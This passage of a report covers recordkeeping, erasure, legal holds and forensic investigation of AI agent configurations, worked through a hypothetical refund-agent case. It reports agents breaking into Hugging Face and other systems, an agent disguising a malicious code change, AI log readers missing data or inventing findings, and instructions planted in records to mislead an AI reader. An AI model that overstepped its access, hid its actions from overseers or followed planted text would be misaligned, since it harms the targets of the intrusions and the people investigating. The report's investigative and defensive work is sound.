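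Companies that make drugs and medical devices must follow 21 CFR Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation on electronic records. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails of the actions that create, modify or delete a record, and a change must not hide what was there before. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself. Part 11 also requires an audit trail for changes to "systems documentation". This provision fits an agent's prompt better than anything in the brokers' rule, because a prompt is a set of operating instructions for a system. However, the regulation dates from 1997, and its drafters can't have had prompts in mind. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in drug submissions expects companies to manage changes to a model over its life, but it covers models that produce evidence, not agents.

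| Rule | What the company keeps | For how long | Does it cover a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs | Automatically recorded events | At least six months | Possibly, by interpretation |
| EU AI Act, documentation | Versions, tests and relevant changes | Ten years from entry into service | Probably, by interpretation |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business records and communications | Typically three or six years | Possibly, by interpretation |
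| 21 CFR Part 11 | Audit trails of records and systems documentation | As long as the underlying record | Probably, by interpretation |

None of them expressly covers it. An operator that wants to be sure it still has its prompts after an incident has to set its own retention period.

### When the operator may refuse to erase

The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The account name d.moreau in change 6 is personal data because it identifies an employee. The retailer may need it in a dispute with its bank or with the employee, so it could keep the name under the legal claims exception for as long as a claim is possible.

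The retailer should, however, erase Keller's note. No law requires the retailer to keep it, there is no dispute over her armchair, and information about her health gets extra protection.

The AI Act doesn't override any of this. The EU restated in the 2026 amendments that the GDPR continues to apply, with narrow exceptions such as correcting bias. An American rule is an even weaker reason to refuse erasure, because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law. A US broker with customers in Germany may therefore have to keep a message under Rule 17a-4 but need another ground under the GDPR for keeping it.

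### Erasing the text and keeping the chain

If the hash chain covered Keller's note directly, nobody could recompute that link after the note was removed. Putting only a digest of the note in the chain and storing the encrypted text elsewhere avoids this problem.

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, encrypts messages, tool arguments and results under a master key. Each row in its audit log also has a number, a decision and a digest of the content, and the chain covers those but not the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the gateway keeps the row but clears its encrypted text, marks it as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. An auditor can still verify the whole chain, because nothing it covers has changed.

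Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure. The term usually means destroying a key so that encrypted text becomes unreadable, but this redaction clears the encrypted text and keeps the master key. Clearing the text is enough in an ordinary database with no other copies, but the retailer keeps one copy under a lock and another with its auditor. The encrypted note would survive in both, and the master key could still decrypt it. Destroying the master key would make the note unreadable, along with everything else encrypted with it.

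The retailer therefore needs a separate key for each piece of text it may have to erase. When the recorder saves Keller's note, it picks a random key, k, and a random salt, s, and computes two values:

```
e = Encrypt(k, note)
d = SHA-256(s followed by note)
```

The encrypted note, e, can go into locked storage. The digest, d, goes into the chain. The key and the salt go into a small key store that allows deletion. To erase the note, the retailer then takes these steps:

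1. It deletes the note from the agent's memory, so that the next session doesn't load it.
2. It destroys k and s, including any backups of them.
3. It deletes e wherever the storage allows, and any unencrypted copies, such as those in the activity log.
4. It adds an entry to the chain with the number of the erased item, the date, the legal reason and the two people who approved the deletion. The entry doesn't name Keller.

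The locked copy of e will remain until 2033, but nobody can read it unless the encryption fails. Deleting the encrypted text is still better where possible, because deleted text can't become readable later. The auditor's copy needs no separate treatment unless the auditor had the key, in which case the auditor has to destroy its copy of the key too.

Whether deleting a key erases a record also depends on how the key was generated. In the Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key but compute it from a key for the whole group. Deleting one event's key doesn't make the event unreadable, because the operator can compute the key again. The operator has to destroy the group's key, after arranging new keys for any events it wants to keep. Independent random keys avoid this problem. They would be inconvenient for a million logged events but not for a few dozen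 configuration records.

If one deletable key protected all of record 6, however, an employee could delete the key and hide the $2,000 limit despite the lock on the record. The retailer should therefore use deletable keys only for the parts it may have to erase, such as memory notes and names. The refund limit, the tool versions and the guardrail settings aren't personal data, so the auditor should hold a backup of the key that protects them. Keeping personal data out of the configuration helps even more. For example, the retailer won't have to erase a line in the system prompt that sends large requests to "the duty manager" instead of to a named colleague.

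### Whether the remaining digest is personal data

After the erasure, the chain still contains d. Kodathala writes that payloads become unrecoverable while each decision remains provable, which may be true without satisfying the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more careful and present erasure as a practical mechanism, not as proof of compliance. They note that compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone can link the remaining details to a person.

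Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to someone whom the organisation or anyone else could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A plain digest of a short text easily meets that test, because someone can recover the text by guessing. In its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, treats encrypted and hashed personal data as still personal. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain where that would conflict with data protection principles. France's regulator was a little more encouraging in 2018, writing that deleting the key behind a keyed digest can bring an organisation closer to the effect of erasure, though it did not call the two equivalent.

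In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's authority for failing banks. It held that coded data can be personal data for an organisation that can trace it to people, but not necessarily for a recipient that can't. The digest is therefore personal data for the retailer while the retailer still has the salt and the note, but perhaps not for an auditor that holds only the digest.

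| What remains after the erasure | Can anyone still link it to Keller? | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| A plain digest of the note | Yes, by guessing the text | Personal data |
| A salted digest, with the salt still in a backup | Yes, for whoever has the backup | Personal data for that organisation |
| A salted digest beside her customer number | Yes, through the number | Personal data |
| A salted digest only, with the salt, key and text destroyed | Not by any practical method | Probably no longer personal data |

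The third row is the easiest to overlook. An operator can destroy every key and still leave the customer number in the unencrypted part of the entry. Timestamps can also identify the customer if another system shows that only one customer was talking to the agent at that moment.

The last row is a reasonable reading of the law, but a regulator could disagree. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so operators should plan on the existing text.

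### Trade secrets, credentials and single entries

A trade secret can stay in the record as long as only people who need it can read it. The retailer can encrypt its prompts and still give an investigator the one they need.

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their keys for this purpose. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys, and can read those events and check them against their digests but can't open the other 997. But a court or regulator that obtains a group's key can read every event in the group, so the method protects secrets only while the operator chooses what to hand over. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could eventually show that an event complied with a policy without revealing the event.

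Showing single entries puts the investigator at a disadvantage, because the retailer picks them. If the bank receives only record 5, it will see a $200 limit and may not think to ask for record 6. The retailer should also supply the list of entry numbers and times, so the bank can see that another configuration took effect at 02:10 on the morning of the refund.

A company can't keep a prompt from a regulator by calling it a trade secret. Companies facing proceedings by the EU's AI Office may see the office's file only on terms that protect other people's business secrets. Under the 2026 amendments, these rules don't stop the AI Office from disclosing and using whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The amendments also allow fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the office's requests, so a company that hands over a redacted prompt should mark what it removed.

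Kodathala's gateway keeps passwords and keys out of the prompt. The agent refers to each secret by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after it has approved the call. The operator can then show an auditor the prompt without first searching it for passwords.

### Suspending deletion after an incident

The operator has to stop scheduled deletion of the relevant records as soon as it learns of a serious incident or expects a legal claim. US courts, for example, can penalise a company that fails to preserve electronic evidence once it could foresee a lawsuit. Someone at the retailer had noticed the sofa refund by 11:05 on 3 March, when the limit went back to $200. With a 30-day retention period, the log of the conversation would have been deleted on 2 April, possibly before the bank had opened a file.

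The suspension, usually called a legal hold, should cover everything an investigator needs to read the record:

- configuration records 5 to 8 and the matching change records
- the activity logs of every session that ran under record 6
- the keys and salts for all of these
- any old versions of the agent's memory, which the platform may delete on its own schedule
- the provider's request logs, which the retailer has to ask the provider to keep

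The keys are easy to forget. A redaction program that skips held entries is no help if another program destroys their keys on schedule.

The hold should cover only records relevant to the incident. The retailer has no reason to keep every customer's conversations since January because of one refund, and would struggle to justify it under the GDPR. If a customer whose conversation is on hold asks for erasure, the retailer can usually refuse for as long as it needs the data for a legal claim, but it should restrict access in the meantime. Each hold needs its own entry in the chain, stating its scope, the reason for it and who ordered it. Someone outside the team under investigation should decide when the hold ends, and the retailer should then carry out the overdue deletions.

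The AI Act also limits what a company may do to the agent after a serious incident. The provider of a high-risk system must investigate without delay, but under the European Commission's *Article 73*, it must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It has at most 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, so the provider doesn't have to understand the cause before reporting.

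artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of this duty, well before the duties to keep logs and documentation. Its present scope is unclear, though, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those the EU postponed. The Commission's guidance on reporting was due in August 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft a year later.

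If the credit agent had caused the incident, staff who rewrote its prompt to see whether the fault went away would be altering the evidence. They could instead test a copy built from the configuration record. They could still stop the agent or cut its limits, because the article requires corrective action and a configuration record made beforehand would preserve the old setup. An agent that can edit its own memory may keep altering the evidence, so the operator should save a copy of the memory and make it read-only before the agent handles another request.

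## Using the record in an investigation

On Friday 6 March 2026, the fraud team at the customer's bank asks the retailer why it refunded $1,400 for a sofa it had sold five months earlier. The retailer gives the case to an investigator who has never worked on the refund agent. The bank wants to know how the agent was configured when it issued the refund, who was responsible for that configuration, and whether the configuration explains the refund. The investigator can use the record store to answer the first question well and the second in part, but needs further tests to answer the third.

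### From the complaint to the configuration

The retailer suspended its scheduled deletions on 3 March, so the investigator first checks that the hold covers the keys as well as the records. The investigator then copies the record store and the gateway's log, hashes each original and its copy to confirm that they match, and works only on the copies.

The investigator must get the checkpoints directly from the outside auditor, because the retailer's staff could supply false ones. The auditor's files show five entries at 02:00 on 3 March, six just after 02:10, and eight by the evening of 5 March. The investigator recomputes the chain and the top digests from the copied records, and the results match the auditor's. If the 03:00 digest had differed, the investigator could have compared the auditor's encrypted copy with the store, record by record, to find the altered entry.

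Record 6 was in force from 02:10 to 11:05 UTC, so it covers a refund at 09:30 UTC. The bank's statement lists that refund at 04:30 because the bank uses New York time. An investigator who read 04:30 as UTC would still choose the right record. But a refund at 13:00 UTC would appear on the statement as 08:00, and the same mistake would lead the investigator to choose record 6 when the agent was running under record 7.

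The gateway's entry for the refund lists record 6, manifest digest K6 and resolved prompt digest R3. The investigator hashes each part of record 6, builds the manifest, hashes it and gets K6. The investigator then fills in "3 March 2026" in the template, hashes the result and gets R3. The prompt that passed through the gateway was therefore the one with the $2,000 limit. The provider can confirm from its own logs that request 58113 arrived.

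Change record 6 lists d.moreau's account, the administrator's console and the reason "Returns backlog", with no approval, waiver or tests. Suppose the activity log shows the customer wrote that the sofa had started to sag, the delivery tool returned the correct date in October, and the agent reasoned that sagging counted as damage. Then the tool was not at fault. The agent had the right date but applied the rule on damaged items too broadly, since the rule covers only items that arrive damaged.

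### What a match or a mismatch supports

The investigator would reach different conclusions if someone had approved the change, or if the gateway's digests had matched nothing in the store.

| Result | The agent | The staff | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digest matches record 6, which had approval | It could approve the amount but misapplied the return rules | d.moreau followed the procedure, and the approver has to justify the decision | It chose the higher limit |
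| The digest matches record 6, which had no approval | The same | Someone using d.moreau's account bypassed the normal route | It let a single account raise the limit |
| The digest matches no record | Nobody can judge its conduct until the text turns up | Nothing about any named person | Its record is wrong or incomplete |

An approval doesn't affect the assessment of the agent, because the model received the same words either way, but it does change who is responsible for the limit. The investigator has to check that the approval came before 02:10 and covered a limit of $2,000, since a later approval, or one for a lower limit, would not excuse the change. If the approval meets both conditions, the retailer can't tell the bank that an employee acted alone.

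Without an approval, the evidence links the change to an account but not yet to a person. The login system may show which device opened the console and whether it passed a second check, such as a code sent to d.moreau's phone. The investigator should also look at how staff normally made changes. If they had used the console without approval for months and no manager objected, it would be unfair to treat this change as misconduct. The investigator can also check the stated reason by counting the returns that were waiting that night. Whoever raised the limit, the record also shows that the retailer's controls were weak, because it had no guardrail to hold a large refund.

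A digest that matches no record may have an ordinary explanation, such as an extra space that the refund service added. The investigator can read the text if the gateway kept it. If the gateway kept only the digest, the investigator can hash likely candidates, such as the template with other refund limits or with sentences from retired versions. A match would almost certainly identify the text. Without a match, the investigator can conclude only that the agent ran on text the retailer didn't record. People with console access will come under suspicion, but a broken recorder would leave the same evidence.

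### Replaying the refund request

To test whether the higher limit mattered, the investigator builds an isolated copy of the agent from record 6 and gives it the customer's messages. Stand-ins replace the tools and return the responses saved in the activity log. The stand-in for pay_refund only records the request, so no money moves. The date in the prompt has to be 3 March, not the day of the test. If the agent does something the log doesn't cover, such as asking a question the customer never answered, the investigator stops the replay and counts it separately.

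The investigator runs this 100 times, then 100 times under record 5, where the only difference is the $200 limit. A further 100 runs use record 6 but leave out the customer's remark about sagging. Suppose every run finishes, with these results:

| Configuration | Customer's message | Runs in which the agent paid |
|---|---|---|
| Record 5 | As sent | 4 of 100 |
| Record 6 | As sent | 71 of 100 |
| Record 6 | Without the remark about sagging | 9 of 100 |

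A single replay under each record could easily have misled the investigator. At these rates, the chance that the agent pays under record 6 and refuses under record 5 is 0.71 × 0.96, or about 68%. In roughly a third of such attempts, the investigator would have seen a different result and might have ruled out the higher limit as the cause.

With 100 runs each, the uncertainty is much smaller. The 95% confidence intervals are about 62% to 79% for record 6 and 2% to 10% for record 5, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The agent made 67 fewer payments under record 5, a 94% drop from the 71 it made under record 6. If the replays are faithful, the refund would very probably not have happened under the old limit. The remark about sagging mattered nearly as much. Removing either cause prevents most of the payments, so it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

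The number of runs also limits what the investigator can conclude if a behavior never appears. If the agent had never paid in 100 runs under record 5, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. An agent that handles thousands of requests will sometimes do things that 100 replays never show, and the investigator is looking at this refund because it was one of the bad outcomes.

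Replays leave out some of the original conditions. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when the lookup service has reached its request limit. A replay would miss this failure if it replaced the service with a stand-in that always responds. The investigator also cannot recreate the exact run of 3 March, because the retailer set no fixed seed and the provider may have changed its machines or hidden instructions since.

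If the provider has retired larch-2-2026-01-20, replays on its successor show only how a different model behaves. The investigator should therefore run the replays within days and save every output, and the retailer should ask the provider to keep the version available while the case is open. Comparing digests doesn't require the model, so it would still show in 2030 which prompt the agent had.

### A change that came first may not be the cause

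The sofa refund followed change 6, but so did everything else the agent did that morning, and the timing alone doesn't show that the change caused the refund. Ezell and colleagues look for a chain of causes, which here would include the higher limit, the customer's remark and the agent's loose reading of "damaged". A configuration change that precedes an incident is one possible link in that chain.

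Investigators can use the gateway's log to test an explanation without a replay. Suppose the agent passed on all 41 requests above $200 in the week before the change, paid 6 of the 8 that arrived while record 6 was in force, and passed on all 5 that afternoon. Any other cause would have to start at about 02:10 and stop at about 11:05 to fit this pattern. This makes a configuration's recorded end time useful, but investigators often forget to look for it.

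Anthropic had both kinds of date when it traced complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 to three changes. It reversed the reduction in reasoning effort on 7 April and fixed the bug that discarded earlier reasoning on 10 April. Even so, its engineers took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause of the bug. At first, neither their own use of the product nor their tests reproduced the reported problems, partly because of two unrelated experiments. One experiment changed how the software displayed the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. A configuration record for the testers' machines is therefore as useful as one for the customers' machines.

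The prompt line limiting reply length had passed several weeks of internal testing before release, and only a broader set of tests revealed its harm, so an investigator who finds no effect has to check whether the tests could have detected one.

Keeping the faulty code also let Anthropic test its review process. The company gave the old changes to two of its models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the necessary code, but Opus 4.6 did not. All of this comes from the company's own account of its records, though the account is unflattering to the company.

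A configuration history also leaves out what people did with an agent's output. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital where an assistant drafts visit notes and several patients then miss follow-up care. They write that investigators would need to know how the assistant's settings changed and how often doctors accepted its suggestions with few edits. The retailer would also need to know how often staff approve the refunds held by the new guardrail in record 8, because the guardrail will do little if they approve every one.

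### What two outside inquiries could see

The retailer's investigator has full access to the record, but outsiders rarely do. Two inquiries in 2026 show how much outsiders' findings depend on what they receive.

The better-supplied inquiry concerned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July and agreed with the researchers on seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure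 and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the researchers hadn't seen it beforehand.

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To test the larger set, the researchers took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the run that wrote it. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that these transcripts covered only a little over 90%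 of the activity because many had gaps. The retailer's investigator could test the gateway's log in the same way, by picking refunds at random from the card company's list and looking for each in the log.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model involved. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant the researchers couldn't run the model for replays.

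OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. The report states that, apart from the redactions it mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to weigh that assurance against the researchers' admission that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

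Asymmetric Security, a firm that investigates cyberattacks, had no access to configuration records when it studied OpenAI agents that reportedly targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes the 48 hours the firm spent on public data. The investigators inferred from the agents' searches that the original task was to research public health and other data, possibly as part of an evaluation. A configuration record would have given them the actual instructions, making much of this inference unnecessary.

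Majid and colleagues found attempts to reach non-public files but no evidence that any succeeded. Some records were missing or inaccessible, however, so on public information alone they couldn't rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. Careful outsiders can often show that an agent tried something, but they need a record they know to be complete to show that it failed.

### When an AI system reads the records

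METR's researchers had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so they had AI agents read most of the material. These agents made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI-written summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

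METR adds that the model doing the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under investigation. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one.

The refund records could mislead an AI reader in the same way. The reason given for change 6, "Returns backlog", sounds routine, so a summary might describe the change as routine maintenance. An instruction planted in the reason field, the customer's messages or the agent's own reasoning could also lead the reader to list the change as approved.

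An ordinary program can do most of the work on configuration records. It can verify the chain, find the record for a given time and list changes that lack an approval, and no wording in the record will alter how it runs. For the long activity logs, an AI reader is often the only practical choice. It should have read-only access to a copy and no other tools, and it should give the entry number behind each finding so that a person can read the original. Using a model from a different provider than the agent's would also help, though both models might follow the same planted instruction.

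### The record as evidence in US courts

Suppose the retailer's insurer refuses to pay for the employee's misconduct, and the dispute reaches a US federal court. The retailer has to show that its copy of record 6 is authentic and that the court may rely on what it contains.

Since December 2017, two rules have let a party prove authenticity with a written certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic system that "produces an accurate result", such as the recorder. Rule 902(14) covers copied data. The notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* explain that a qualified person can certify that the copy and the original have the same hash value. The party using the certificate must notify the other side so that it can raise a real challenge before the trial.

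Such a certificate establishes only that a record is authentic. U.S. Courts gives the example of a spreadsheet that is known to have come from a particular computer but can still contain unreliable figures. A certificate under Rule 902(14) would show that the insurer has an exact copy of the file that was in the store on 6 March. The retailer needs the auditor's checkpoint to show that the file was the same at 03:00 on 3 March.

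The change record also contains statements by people, such as the reason for the change. An out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true is normally hearsay, which courts exclude unless an exception applies. *§ 33.10 Business Records*, from a legal reference work, lists the conditions of the exception for business records, Rule 803(6). Someone must have made the record at or near the time of the event, from firsthand knowledge or from information given by a person who had it. The organisation must keep such records as part of its regular activity and make them as a regular practice. A custodian, another qualified witness or a certificate must show all this. The exception does not apply if the source or the method of preparation suggests that the record is untrustworthy.

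Record 6 fits these conditions well because the recorder wrote it two seconds after the change, as it does for every change. An account typed up on 9 March for the insurer would fit them badly. If the agent or an interested administrator could have edited the store, the insurer would have a good argument that the record is untrustworthy. The bank's position is different because a company's own statements are generally not hearsay when its opponent uses them against it.

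The missing approval can be evidence. Rule 803(7), as reproduced by the Colorado Judicial Branch, lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that something didn't happen, if the organisation regularly recorded such things and the circumstances don't suggest a lack of trustworthiness. The retailer could use the "none" in change 6 to argue that nobody approved it. The argument would be much weaker if the gateway's digest had matched no record, because the store would already have missed one change.

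Digests and log entries come from ordinary programs, but a party might also offer an AI system's conclusions, such as a summary of the activity log. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the reliability tests for expert testimony to AI output that would count as such testimony if a person gave it, even if the party offering it called no expert. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafted the rule, and Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) contains a revised version that would ordinarily require an expert. Under the notes to that draft, courts should consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A sound configuration record would help an operator answer those questions.

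The drafting committee decided in May 2026 not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. In June, the senior committee sent it back for revision and further study, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The drafting committee scheduled an October symposium on whether any rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

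This leaves a gap when non-experts testify about AI output. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. A manager at the retailer might similarly try to testify that an AI system had read the logs and blamed d.moreau. The retailer would do better to have an expert run the replays and explain them in court, where the insurer can question the method.

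### The Post Office Horizon cases

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, often for theft or false accounting. The cases relied on an accounting system called Horizon, which showed money missing from the branches. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions, and it treated Horizon's figures as reliable.

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in a civil case brought by Alan Bates and 554 others. He found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that its original version was "not remotely robust". He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could add, change or delete a branch's transactions without the branch operator's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament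 overturned hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Defendants prosecuted by the Post Office had little chance of finding such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault reports and the transaction logs. Fujitsu also kept a protected audit copy of the transactions, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining it, so defendants who never saw the copy could not use it.

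If the retailer accuses d.moreau, it will be the employer, the accuser and the keeper of the record, much as the Post Office was. d.moreau's lawyer should get the checkpoints directly from the auditor. The lawyer should also get the console's login records, the names of everyone with administrator access, and a list of the recorder's known faults. If the retailer had kept its change history in a database that its administrators could edit, the entry naming d.moreau would prove little more than Horizon's figures did.
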